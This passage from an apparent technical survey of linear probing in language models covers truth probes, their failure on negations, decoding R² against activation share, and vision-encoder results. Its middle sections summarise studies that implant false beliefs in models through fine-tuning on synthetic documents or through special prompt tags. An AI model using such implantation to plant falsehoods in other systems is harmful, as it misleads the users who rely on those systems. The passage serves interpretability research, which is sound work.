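However, varied training text does not always lead to one shared representation. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on biographies and on questions and answers about the same facts. The two formats competed for capacity, and the models did worse than ones that used separate tokens for each format, which was designed to prevent sharing. If a model stores two copies of a fact, a probe fitted on one format could miss the copy that the model uses in the other.

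### What a truth probe is given

The biography probes start from a name and have to produce the value. A truth probe starts from a complete claim, so the value is already in the input:

| | Content probe | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | "Anya Briar Forger" | "Anya Briar Forger worked at Meta Platforms" |
| Probe's output | An employer | The probability that the claim is true |
| Score from guessing | About 1.5% | 50%, if half the claims are true |
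| What a high score shows | The value is readable from the name | The model's activations separate right values from wrong ones |

A model could pass the truth probe's test while failing the content probe's, just as a student who cannot recall the capital of Kazakhstan may still pick it out of a list. Truth probes also have the advantage that a single one can cover employers, capitals and translations, whereas a content probe needs a new set of weights for every relation.

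Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained influential truth probes in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to handle correctly, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", so that a failure would reflect the probe and not a gap in the model's knowledge. To decide where to probe, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on a false statement about Chicago and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement about Toronto. Replacing activations at the statement's last word and closing full stop made the model more likely to label the false statement "TRUE", so they probed the full stop, at layer 15 in this model.

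Their preferred probe needs no training in the usual sense. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and that of the false ones, $\mu^-$, and uses the line between them:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a probability. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. For new statements from the same dataset, they use $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$ instead, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the probe to cancel features that overlap with truth, as the probe along (1, −1) cancelled longitude in the two-dimensional example. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, always includes such a tilt. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions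 had more effect on the model's output when Marks and Tegmark intervened along them.

### Negated statements

Truth probes have a history of failing on statements unlike those they were trained on. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small nonlinear network, on LLaMA 30b. They trained it on statements about several topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen. On scientific facts, using last-layer activations, it was right 82.6% of the time. When they negated the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing.

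They then added the original scientific facts to the training set, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%, and to 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tried. They concluded that the probes had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. Ignoring the word "not" can't fully explain these results, because a probe that did so would have classified each negated statement the same way as the original and been right only about 17% of the time.

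Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations suggest what such a feature might be. The plots show statements about cities and the negations of those statements along the directions of greatest variation. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the one for the negations in earlier layers, nearly perpendicular to it in an intermediate layer, and aligned with it in later layers.

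Marks and Tegmark explained this with two features, one for truth and one for close association. Paris and France are closely associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". If the training set has no negations, a probe cannot distinguish the two features. Sentence probability can be confused with truth in the same way. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the city statements, but at −0.63 for their negations. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negations in some training sets. As a further control, they trained probes on text without factual content, ending in either a likely or an unlikely word.

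Larger models seem to represent truth more consistently. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found a consistent truth direction only in some models, and it was stronger in more capable ones. Probes trained on simple statements could transfer to negations and to question answering. *Truth is universal*, which aimed to fix the failure on negations, reports a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple statements.

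Answers that a model writes itself are harder to judge than simple statements. They also add new confounders, because wrong answers may be longer or phrased differently from right ones. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) removed these cues in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Each answer appears in training equally often with each label, so its length alone cannot help the probe.

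The probes were trained only on trivia questions and tested on two other datasets, using models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Nonlinear probes reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on one dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. They beat probes trained with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of six comparisons, although those probes also read a different token. An AUROC of 0.57 is little better than chance, so transfer remains weak even with these controls.

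On the trivia questions, the nonlinear probes scored 0.69 to 0.76 and the best linear ones 0.61 to 0.71. Bhandari and colleagues took this as evidence that a single direction misses part of the correctness signal. But their labels put linear probes at a disadvantage. Suppose the activation is the sum of one direction for "the answer is correct" and another for "the last word is True". The right verdict depends on whether the two match, which a weighted sum can't represent. A linear probe would therefore score 0.5 even if correctness were perfectly linear. It can succeed only if the model has already computed whether the two match.

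### How a truth direction can emerge

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why learning to predict the next token would produce a direction for truth. It proposes that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model can predict text better if it represents whether the text so far has been true. In a set of 2,913 news articles annotated for whether each event happened, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

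They tested the idea on a one-layer transformer with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Each training sequence has the form

$$x \;\; y \;\; x' \;\; y'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes. In 99% of sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the model notices that $y$ is wrong for $x$, it should stop expecting the right attribute for $x'$. With a very large number of attributes, noticing this would save about 0.08 bits per sequence when 99% are true, compared with a full bit when half are.

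The small benefit may explain why the model was slow to learn to distinguish true from false sequences. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then confidently predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences, where that prediction was wrong. A linear classifier could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, when the separation appeared abruptly. At around the same time, the model's predictions on false sequences became less confident.

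In a simplified version of the model, the subject $x$ adds a vector for the attribute that the model predicts, and the attribute $y$ subtracts a vector for the one that actually appeared. The two vectors largely cancel if the attributes match, and both remain if they differ, so the total is longer in a false sequence. A linear probe cannot detect a difference in length alone, but the normalisation step rescales all the activations to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear classifier can separate true from false sequences at that token in this model.

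Between batches 1,000 and 7,500, a content probe would have succeeded on the same facts for which a truth probe would have failed. The model was already predicting the right attributes, and its output layer is a linear readout of the final activation, so the attribute values were linearly readable even though truth was not.

Small transformers trained on real-world facts in English went through the same two phases. Some of the predictions also held for Llama-3-8B, where putting two false sentences before a statement instead of two true ones lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.6. Ravfogel and colleagues present the toy model as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one. In the toy model, "truth" means only the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training, so a probe that reads this direction could also classify a popular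 misconception as true.

### False facts implanted by fine-tuning

If truth probes track what a model has absorbed from its training text, they should classify a false claim as true after the model has been trained to believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all treated a false claim as fact, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried to instil the same claims by putting a persuasive text in the prompt and by editing the model's weights directly.

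They first trained an ordinary truth probe at layer 35 on 200 general-knowledge answers, then tested it on each false claim and the true fact that the claim was meant to replace. An implant counted as successful if the probe classified the false claim as true and the true fact as false. Both fine-tuning and prompting had high success rates, except on the most egregious claims.

The result for prompting makes this test hard to trust as a measure of belief. Prompted and fine-tuned models both passed it, but in conversation the prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while the fine-tuned ones usually defended it.

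Slocum and colleagues therefore built a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe at layer 15 on statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting signs of synthetic training. It still identified most of the implanted false facts as false. It missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

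Slocum and colleagues call the claims that the probe did not detect "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. The test supports a weaker conclusion, since a probe trained on only 59 facts may miss a direction that more data would reveal. The results for the claims it did detect are also ambiguous. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features for how normal a text is, so it may have detected the style of the documents. Slocum and colleagues also point out that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

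### False facts in the prompt

Fine-tuning a separate model for every false fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document was written as if a false claim were true, and was preceded by that claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen and measured its "belief rate", the share of responses that acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

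We would learn little from a content probe here, because the prompt states the claim. It is more useful to test whether the activations mark the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger did this with a Jacobian lens instead of training a truth probe. The lens is a linear map that translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones.

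Under pressure, however, the trained model dropped its claims more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact. An internal test found no sign of disbelief in a claim even though the model did not hold it firmly, as was also the case with Slocum and colleagues' prompted models.

### Rare facts in an open training corpus

Studies of invented and implanted facts don't show how models learn facts in ordinary training. *LUMOS* examines ordinary training with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. It counts how often each entity's exact name appears in that text, then compares common entities with those that appear exactly once. Its four-option multiple-choice questions come from the passages that mention the entities.

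The 7B model answered 53.6% of questions about rare entities correctly, where chance is 25%. The linear probe scored 84.3% on the same questions. *LUMOS* concludes that models "internally encode rare facts with high separability (84%)" but fail to express them.

The two percentages measure different things. The probe predicts whether an answer is correct, and its score is the average probability it gives to the correct answers. The probabilities it gives to wrong answers don't affect the score, so a probe that returned 0.84 for every answer, right or wrong, would also score 84%. *LUMOS* says that its measures are not directly comparable and relies on how each one ranks the conditions. But those rankings are odd too, because the 32B model was right more often about common entities than rare ones (92.2% against 68.2%), while the probe scored lower on the common entities (72.3% against 84.3%).

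*LUMOS* also reports a fairer comparison. A second classifier, using the method that Levinstein and Herrmann had tested, rates all four answers from the model's activations and picks the one with the highest rating. Its accuracy has the same 25% chance level as the model's own:

| OLMo 2 model | Rare entities: model | Rare entities: classifier | Common entities: model | Common entities: classifier |
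|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 53.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 90.8% |
| 13B | 60.9% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| 32B | 68.2% | 79.4% | 92.2% | 93.0% |

The gap between the classifier's accuracy and the model's shrinks from 22 points to 11 for rare entities as the models grow, and is small throughout for common ones. This is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the answers, but the gap probably overstates how much. The model's accuracy is averaged over eleven responses, ten of them sampled according to its probabilities, while the classifier's is based only on its most probable answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 54%, only about half its responses are correct, even though that answer is its most probable one.

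The classifier may also benefit from clues in the text. On one set of questions about events after the training data ended, it picked the right answer 52.9% of the time with the 7B model. *LUMOS* had already removed every question from this set that any of the models could answer without seeing the options. On another such set, the classifier scored 34.6%. The models cannot have memorised these events, so the classifier must sometimes pick the right answer from its wording or general plausibility.

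Even a perfect score on this test would show recognition, not recall, a distinction that *LUMOS* also draws. The correct answer is part of the input, and the probe only has to detect that it fits. Saying that the model "encodes" the fact suggests that the value is available from the name alone, which only a content probe could test. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are consistent with such a probe either succeeding or failing. An entity that appears once in the corpus resembles a person with a single biography, whose employer the probe could not read from the name. But the corpus also describes many other entities in varied ways, and adding people with varied biographies raised accuracy on the single-biography group to 86.8%.

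## Decoding score and activation share: two meanings of variance explained

A perfect score from a content probe means that the activations predict the employer perfectly, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference between two people's activations is related to where they work. Activation share measures this by reversing the regression and predicting the activations from the employer.

### Two regressions in opposite directions

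Let $x$ be the activation and $z$ the fact's value, written as a number. Decoding R² is the score computed earlier for the five cities, written here for the best possible linear probe:

$$R^2_{\text{dec}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,(z - w\cdot x - b)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(z-\bar z)^2}$$

Activation share takes the best linear prediction of the activation from the fact and compares its error with the variance of the activation, summed over all its coordinates:

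$$S = 1 - \frac{\min_{a,m}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - a z - m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over entities, $a$ is the change in the predicted activation when the fact increases by one unit, and $m$ is a constant vector. If the fact is latitude, the denominator of the decoding R² is in squared degrees, while the denominator of the activation share is in squared units of the residual stream and covers everything that varies between places.

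Both quantities become simpler along the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions that also explained the effect of ridge regression. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the activations along component $j$, and $\rho_j$ the correlation between the fact and the position along that component. With unlimited data and no penalty,

$$R^2_{\text{dec}} = \sum_j \rho_j^2, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, \rho_j^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

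Decoding R² adds up the squared correlations and gives every component the same weight, however little the activations vary along it. Activation share averages the same squared correlations, weighted by each component's variance. If we multiply all the values along one component by ten, the probe can divide its weight for that component by ten and make the same predictions, so decoding R² stays the same. Activation share changes because the component now has a hundred times as much variance.

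The idea of fitting both directions comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image-recognition networks with neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. Mappings between a network and a brain worked better in one direction than the other, while mappings between two monkeys were symmetric. The paper took this asymmetry as a sign of a real mismatch between network and brain.

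### Two invented models

The following two models show how far apart the figures can be.

In model A, the activations vary along 1,000 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1, and the position along one of them is an exact linear function of latitude. In model B, one direction has variance 1,000, of which latitude linearly explains 400. The other directions have a total variance of 200, none of it related to latitude.

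| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the direction that carries latitude | 1 | 1,000 |
| Part of it that is linear in latitude | 1 | 400 |
| Total variance of the activations | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Decoding R² | 1/1 = 1.0 | 400/1,000 = 0.4 |
| Activation share | 1/1,000 = 0.1% | 400/1,200 = 33% |

A probe on model A predicts every city's latitude exactly, although latitude accounts for almost none of the variation in activations between cities. On model B, latitude accounts for a third of that variation, but the probe's typical error is still 77% of the standard deviation of the latitudes (the square root of 0.6). Ranking the two models by how much they "represent" latitude would therefore put A first by decoding score and B first by activation share.

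The decoding R² measures how well a city's latitude can be recovered from the activations, while the activation share shows whether latitude is one of the main ways the activations differ from each other. The model can still use a fact with a small activation share, because a later layer can read a low-variance direction with large weights. However, a small share is easy to confuse with chance. With 1,000 cities, even a column of random numbers would have an activation share of about 0.1%.

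### Linear world models and random features

Kutluozen and colleagues use the difference between the two regressions to ask when a successful probe is evidence of a linear representation. They define a strong version of the claim, which they call a linear world model. A network has one if its activations are, up to a limited remainder, a linear function of the facts:

$$x = W\tilde z + \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2\, \lVert W\rVert^2$$

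Here $\tilde z$ contains the chosen facts, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with them, and $\lVert W\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$, equals the variance due to the facts. The ratio of leftover variance to fact-related variance is therefore at most $\sigma^2$, and the activation share is at least $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. This ratio is 800 to 400, or 2, for model B and 999 for model A. The definition sets no threshold, so it is best read as one end of a scale. It also applies only to a stated set of facts, so a network could be close to a linear world model of latitude and longitude but far from one of population.

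At the other end of the scale is a network that computes a great many functions of its input, among which the fact happens to be recoverable. Such a network need not have learned anything. Take a large number of features, each a random nonlinear function of the input, and suppose that the fact is a reasonably smooth function of the same input. The fact can then be written as an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with $d$ random features contains a sample from that population, and the average over the sample is a weighted sum of the network's activations, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. As with any sample average, the error shrinks as the sample grows:

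$$\text{expected squared error} \;\le\; \frac{k\,K^2 B^2}{d}$$

In this bound, $k$ is the number of facts, $K$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $B$ measures how irregularly the facts depend on the input. Doubling the width halves the bound. With enough random features, decoding R² therefore approaches 1 for any such fact, although the bound does not show whether real networks are wide enough.

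The activation share can meanwhile go to zero. Kutluozen and colleagues give the example of a network that copies $k$ uncorrelated facts, each with variance 1, into $k$ coordinates and fills $M$ others with unrelated values of variance $s^2$. The probe is perfect for any $M$, but the activation share is

$$S = \frac{k}{k + s^2 M}$$

Model A is the case with one fact, 999 other coordinates and $s^2 = 1$.

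Transformers provide an even simpler case at the start of a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on an artificial language whose rules allow only 256 two-token openings. Because the activations have 768 dimensions, more than the number of openings, a linear probe can recover any property of the opening, even from a randomly initialised layer. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this problem, because they begin with the same 256 openings.

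The argument about random features is weaker for learned facts. An invented person's employer is not a smooth function of the letters in the name, so $B$ is enormous, and a random network could help a probe on new names only to the extent that the spelling reveals the employer. A high decoding R² on held-out names is therefore better evidence of learning than a high R² for an object's position in a picture, because the picture itself contains the position. However, a high decoding R² on held-out names is not evidence of a large activation share.

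### The ceiling

Model A's share of 0.1% looks tiny, but no single fact could have had a larger one. A linear function of one number can only move the activation back and forth along one line, and no line carries more variance than the leading principal component. More generally, Kutluozen and colleagues prove that if the facts amount to $r$ independent numbers, then

$$S \;\le\; C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

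where the $\lambda$s are the component variances in descending order. This is the ceiling of the activation share. In model A it is 1/1,000 for a single fact, so latitude reaches 100% of its ceiling. In model B it is 1,000/1,200, or 83%, and latitude reaches 40%.

These percentages match the two decoding R² values, and the formulas in terms of components show why. Dividing the activation share of a single fact by its ceiling gives

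$$\frac{S}{C_1} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_1}\, \rho_j^2 \;\le\; \sum_j \rho_j^2 = R^2_{\text{dec}}$$

For a single fact, the fraction of the ceiling cannot exceed the decoding R², and the two are equal when the fact lies entirely on the leading component, as in both invented models. For a set of facts, the fraction can exceed the average decoding R² if one fact dominates the activations and the probe cannot recover the others.

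*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) pooled activations from every layer and token within each of six language models, rescaled each activation to length 1, and found that 30 components out of several thousand held 40 to 90% of the variance, depending on the model. In this pooled data, any set of facts that amounts to 30 numbers can therefore account for at most that share of the variance. The ceiling for one fact could be as low as 1.3% in the model with the 40% figure, if all 30 components were equally large. A probe study would have to compute its own ceiling from the activations it uses, since activations at the last token of a name vary in different ways from activations at all tokens.

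If every direction has the same variance, any fact with its own direction reaches 100% of the ceiling, as in model A, so reaching the ceiling is not notable in itself. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting the fraction alongside the raw activation share, not in place of it.

### Spectral concentration

Another measure shows how much the leading components themselves depend on the facts. Kutluozen and colleagues keep only the top $m$ components, rescale each to variance 1, and compute the activation share of the result. Because the rescaled components count equally, this share is the average fraction of a component's variance that is linear in the facts. They call its value at $m = r$ the spectral concentration. For a single fact, the spectral concentration is $\rho_1^2$, the fact's squared correlation with the leading component. In model B it is 0.4.

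In model A, spectral concentration has no definite value because all 1,000 directions have the same variance. If latitude's direction had very slightly more variance than the rest, spectral concentration would be 1, and if it had slightly less, it would be 0. The activation share would stay at 0.1% in both cases. Spectral concentration is only useful when the leading components have clearly more variance than the others.

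The figure also depends on $m$. For a near-perfect linear world model of three facts with a little noise, it is above 0.95 at $m = 3$ and below 0.30 at $m = 64$, because the rescaling amplifies directions that contain only noise. A curve that falls as $m$ grows is therefore not evidence against a linear representation.

Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test in the decoding direction by fitting probes on only the leading components of Llama-2's activations. Their curves plot the running total $\rho_1^2 + \dots + \rho_m^2$ on held-out entities as $m$ increases. The curves show which components contain the information about place and time, but calculating its activation share would also require the variance of each component.

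### A simulation with a known answer

To check that these measures can separate the two kinds of network, Kutluozen and colleagues built a case in which they knew the facts exactly. They drew pairs of random numbers, applied 256 fixed random cosine functions to each pair, and fed only the results to a small network. They left some copies of the network untrained and trained others to report the original two numbers through a linear readout, some with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and some without.

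At a width of 1,024, the results were as follows:

| Network | Decoding R² | Activation share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Untrained | 1.0 | about 0.2 | 0.25 |

Decoding R² does not distinguish these networks, because even the untrained one already reached about 1 at a width of around 100. The activation share differs across all three, and two networks can be equally good at a task even when it accounts for quite different shares of their variance.

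An activation share depends partly on the input. A linear function of the two numbers already explains about 25% of the variance of the input cosines, and a random network preserves some of that linear relationship. This is why the untrained network has a share of 0.2 without having learned anything.

The last column also shows a weakness of the ceiling. The activation share is about 98% of the ceiling in the network without weight decay and roughly 80% even in the untrained one, so dividing by the ceiling nearly removes the difference seen in the raw share. Spectral concentration has the same problem here, since it rises to 0.71 in the untrained network at this width. The raw activation share is the most informative figure in this simulation.

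### Results from vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the measures to pretrained vision encoders, which convert an image into a vector. They left language models to future work and mentioned published probes for space and time as a possible next case.

The main test used computer-generated scenes with four people and two animals, and the facts were the 12 coordinates of their positions. Linear probes on the summary vector of DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels, had an average decoding R² of 0.88. Together, the 12 coordinates accounted for only 0.18 of the variance of that vector, compared with an activation share of 0.02 for an untrained copy of the network.

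In one of the two drawing styles, the ceiling was 0.61 and the activation share was 0.21, so the coordinates explained 35% of the variance that any 12 numbers could explain. The untrained copy reached 5%. Pretraining had clearly made positions one of the larger sources of variance, but the network was far from being a linear world model of them.

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the test on other encoders, tuning the probes' ridge penalty for each network, which raised DINOv3's decoding R² to 0.91:

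| Encoder | Decoding R², trained | Decoding R², untrained | Activation share, trained | Activation share, untrained | Fraction of ceiling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.023 | 38% |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.023 | 31% |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.024 | 26% |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.224 | 0.028 | 35% |
| DeiT | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.186 | 0.020 | 27% |
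| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.020 | 27% |

Within the DINOv3 family, decoding R² rises from 0.855 in the small model to 0.914 in the large one, while the activation share falls by a third. The larger models presumably represent more things besides position. If language models behave the same way, a lower activation share in a larger model would not be evidence that it represents the fact less well.

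An untrained network sometimes has a larger activation share than a trained one. On dSprites, a set of pictures of one simple shape on a plain background, the untrained DINOv3 had an activation share of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, although the facts could be decoded much better from the trained network (R² of 0.42 against 0.16). In pictures this simple, position and size account for much of the variation in the pixels, so they also account for much of the variation in a random network whose activations stay close to the pixels. On 3D Shapes, a similar dataset, the raw pixels had an activation share of 0.84. Neither a large activation share nor a high decoding R² is therefore proof of learning.

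The outcome can also depend on how the researcher codes the facts as numbers. On 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3's activation share was 0.56 below the untrained network's when angles were coded as sines and cosines and categories were left out, but 0.08 above it when every property was coded by its position in a list. For learned facts, we can similarly code a year of death as one number, which allows the activation to move along a single line, or as a century, which gives each century its own average activation. The activation shares under the two codings would not be comparable.

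A network can also encode a fact that has a low share. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that their measures give low values to facts on rarely used or low-variance directions, and to facts that a network encodes faithfully along a curve.

### Transfer across conditions

In their remaining test, which does not involve variance, they checked whether a probe still works when something irrelevant changes. If a network has one direction for horizontal position, a probe trained on scenes in one drawing style should work on scenes in another. The program could draw every layout either as an underwater scene or as a western one, so Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on each style and tested them on the other.

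For DINOv3, using features averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. R² is a poor measure here because the features have different scales in the two styles. On DINOv3's summary vector, R² dropped to −58.8, but rescaling the predictions with data from the new style raised it to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

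Transfer did not separate trained from untrained networks in every case. The untrained CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained version. The test makes most sense as a supplement to the other measures. For language models, the equivalent test would change the wording or the type of entity, or hold out a continent, as Barenholtz did with places.

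### Both figures in transformers

A few transformer studies report both quantities, or similar ones. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports the largest activation shares among them. Its transformers predict the next step of a random walk. Three numbers, two for the walker's average displacement and one for the time, accounted for 0.86 to 0.99 of the variance in the activations just after the first attention sublayer.

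Before fitting, the study averaged the activations of all walks that reach the same square at the same time, which removes any variance due to the route. The figure is therefore a share of the variance among these averages, and the share for individual walks could be lower.

The study also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They predicted the next step about as well as the transformers, and probes could recover the same three numbers from them, but those numbers accounted for only 0.48 to 0.79 of the variance in the activations. The gap between decoding score and activation share was wider for the quantities that determine the next-step probabilities. In the version of the task with obstacles, probes decoded these quantities with a score of about 0.99, but their activation share was only 0.13. Two networks can therefore do a task about equally well, on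 the same data, and still have very different activation shares.

Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language shows the same separation within a single transformer. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which produces two symbols, each of which produces two more, until the fifth level yields 32 tokens. At the third layer, a linear readout almost perfectly recovered the hidden symbol governing the first eight tokens, even at positions where that symbol accounted for at most about 10% of the variance.

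Neither study involves learned facts in the strict sense, since the input determines the walker's position and the hidden symbols. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* They trained small models on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, covering 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. These looped models run the same block of layers several times.

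An employer or a birth city is a category, so the best linear prediction of the activation is the average activation of everyone with that value. If group $g$ contains $n_g$ activations with average $\bar x_g$, the activation share becomes

$$S = \frac{\sum_g n_g \lVert \bar x_g - \bar x\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar x\rVert^2}$$

This formula counts some chance variation as explained. Massoli and colleagues measured 1,000 people at a time, with 200 possible birth cities, so each city had about five people. Even if they had assigned the cities at random, the city averages would have accounted for about a fifth of the variance between people. They therefore shuffled the values among the people, recomputed the share, and subtracted it from the original share.

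After this correction, the correct values accounted for 0.15 to 0.17 of the variance at the last loop in models trained on 20,000 people, 0.09 with 50,000, and 0.05 with 100,000. For people who were not in the training data, the figure was within 0.01 of zero, so the value-related variance came from memorising the people in the training data.

The facts were equally readable in all the models. Massoli and colleagues measured readability in bits with a tuned lens, which applies a fitted linear map to the activation and passes the result through the model's own output layer. Perfect knowledge of a birth city is worth 7.64 bits, since there are 200 cities. At the last loop, the lens recovered about 94 to 98% of the maximum for each kind of fact, and changing the number of people changed the result by less than 0.007 bits. Like a decoding R², this measures how well the fact can be predicted from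 the activation, but in different units. It barely changed when the activation share fell threefold.

Sparse autoencoders divide the variance in another way. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a limited number of features from a large learned dictionary. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained one on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations at the last token of prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The full dictionary of 1,024 features reconstructed 99.7% of the variance. The fifteen features that responded most selectively to a particular name as the answer reconstructed 30.7%, and the most selective one alone reconstructed 3.4%.

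Munigety concludes correctly that the fifteen interpreted features capture a minority of what the activation contains, but 30.7% is not the activation share of the name. The figure depends on which features count as selective, and when Munigety tested names absent from the autoencoder's training data, other features responded to them most strongly. The names also appear in the prompt, so they are not learned facts. Still, the case shows that a feature can track a name almost perfectly and account for little of the variance.

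### Dividing one fact's R² by the sum

Normalising each decoding R² by the total for all the facts tested gives shares that add up to 100%:

$$q_i = \frac{R_i^2}{R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_k^2}$$

The R² for year of birth is a fraction of the variance in years, and the R² for the latitude of a birthplace is a fraction of the variance in latitudes, so their sum is not a fraction of anything. Dividing each score by the sum therefore doesn't give shares of a common total. If twenty facts score 0.9 each, the scores add up to 18 and each fact gets a share of 5%, the same share it would get if they had all scored 0.1.

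The shares $q_i$ also have no fixed relationship to the activation shares. Suppose that each of the 1,000 directions in model A carries its own fact. Then every decoding R² is 1, and every $q_i$ and every activation share is 0.1%. If the model now writes latitude 100 times as strongly, so that its direction has variance 10,000, the activation share of latitude rises to 10,000/10,999, or 91%, but its $q_i$ stays at 0.1%.

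Correlated facts cause further trouble. Suppose that probes score 0.6 for year of birth and 0.3 for latitude of birthplace, so that the shares are 67% and 33%. We then add the year in which each person turned six. It is the year of birth plus six, so it also scores 0.6, and the shares become 40%, 40% and 20%. Dates now appear to take up 80% of the representation instead of 67%, because we counted the same information twice. (When the scores are small, the ratio is unstable as well.)

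Obvious duplicates are easy to remove, but partial overlap is normal. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested which quantities language models track when they do arithmetic, and found that 89% of the 1,620 combinations it tried were decodable. But the probe directions for two quantities were closer than chance would predict in 80% of pairs for addition and 90% for multiplication, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits.

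A fact can have a positive decoding score even if the activation does not encode it separately. Cagnetta and Acevedo consider an activation that encodes only one token. The hidden symbol above that token in the tree is correlated with it, so a probe can partly decode the hidden symbol. In their trained transformer, such symbols had a decoding R² of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the activation encoded the symbols below them. Adding up the R² values would count these symbols as additional content.

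A real partition needs a single denominator, which means predicting the activations from all the facts at once. With two facts, a joint regression divides the total variance of the activations as follows:

$$\text{total} = \lVert a_1\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_1) + \lVert a_2\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_2) + 2\,(a_1\cdot a_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_1,z_2) + \text{residual}$$

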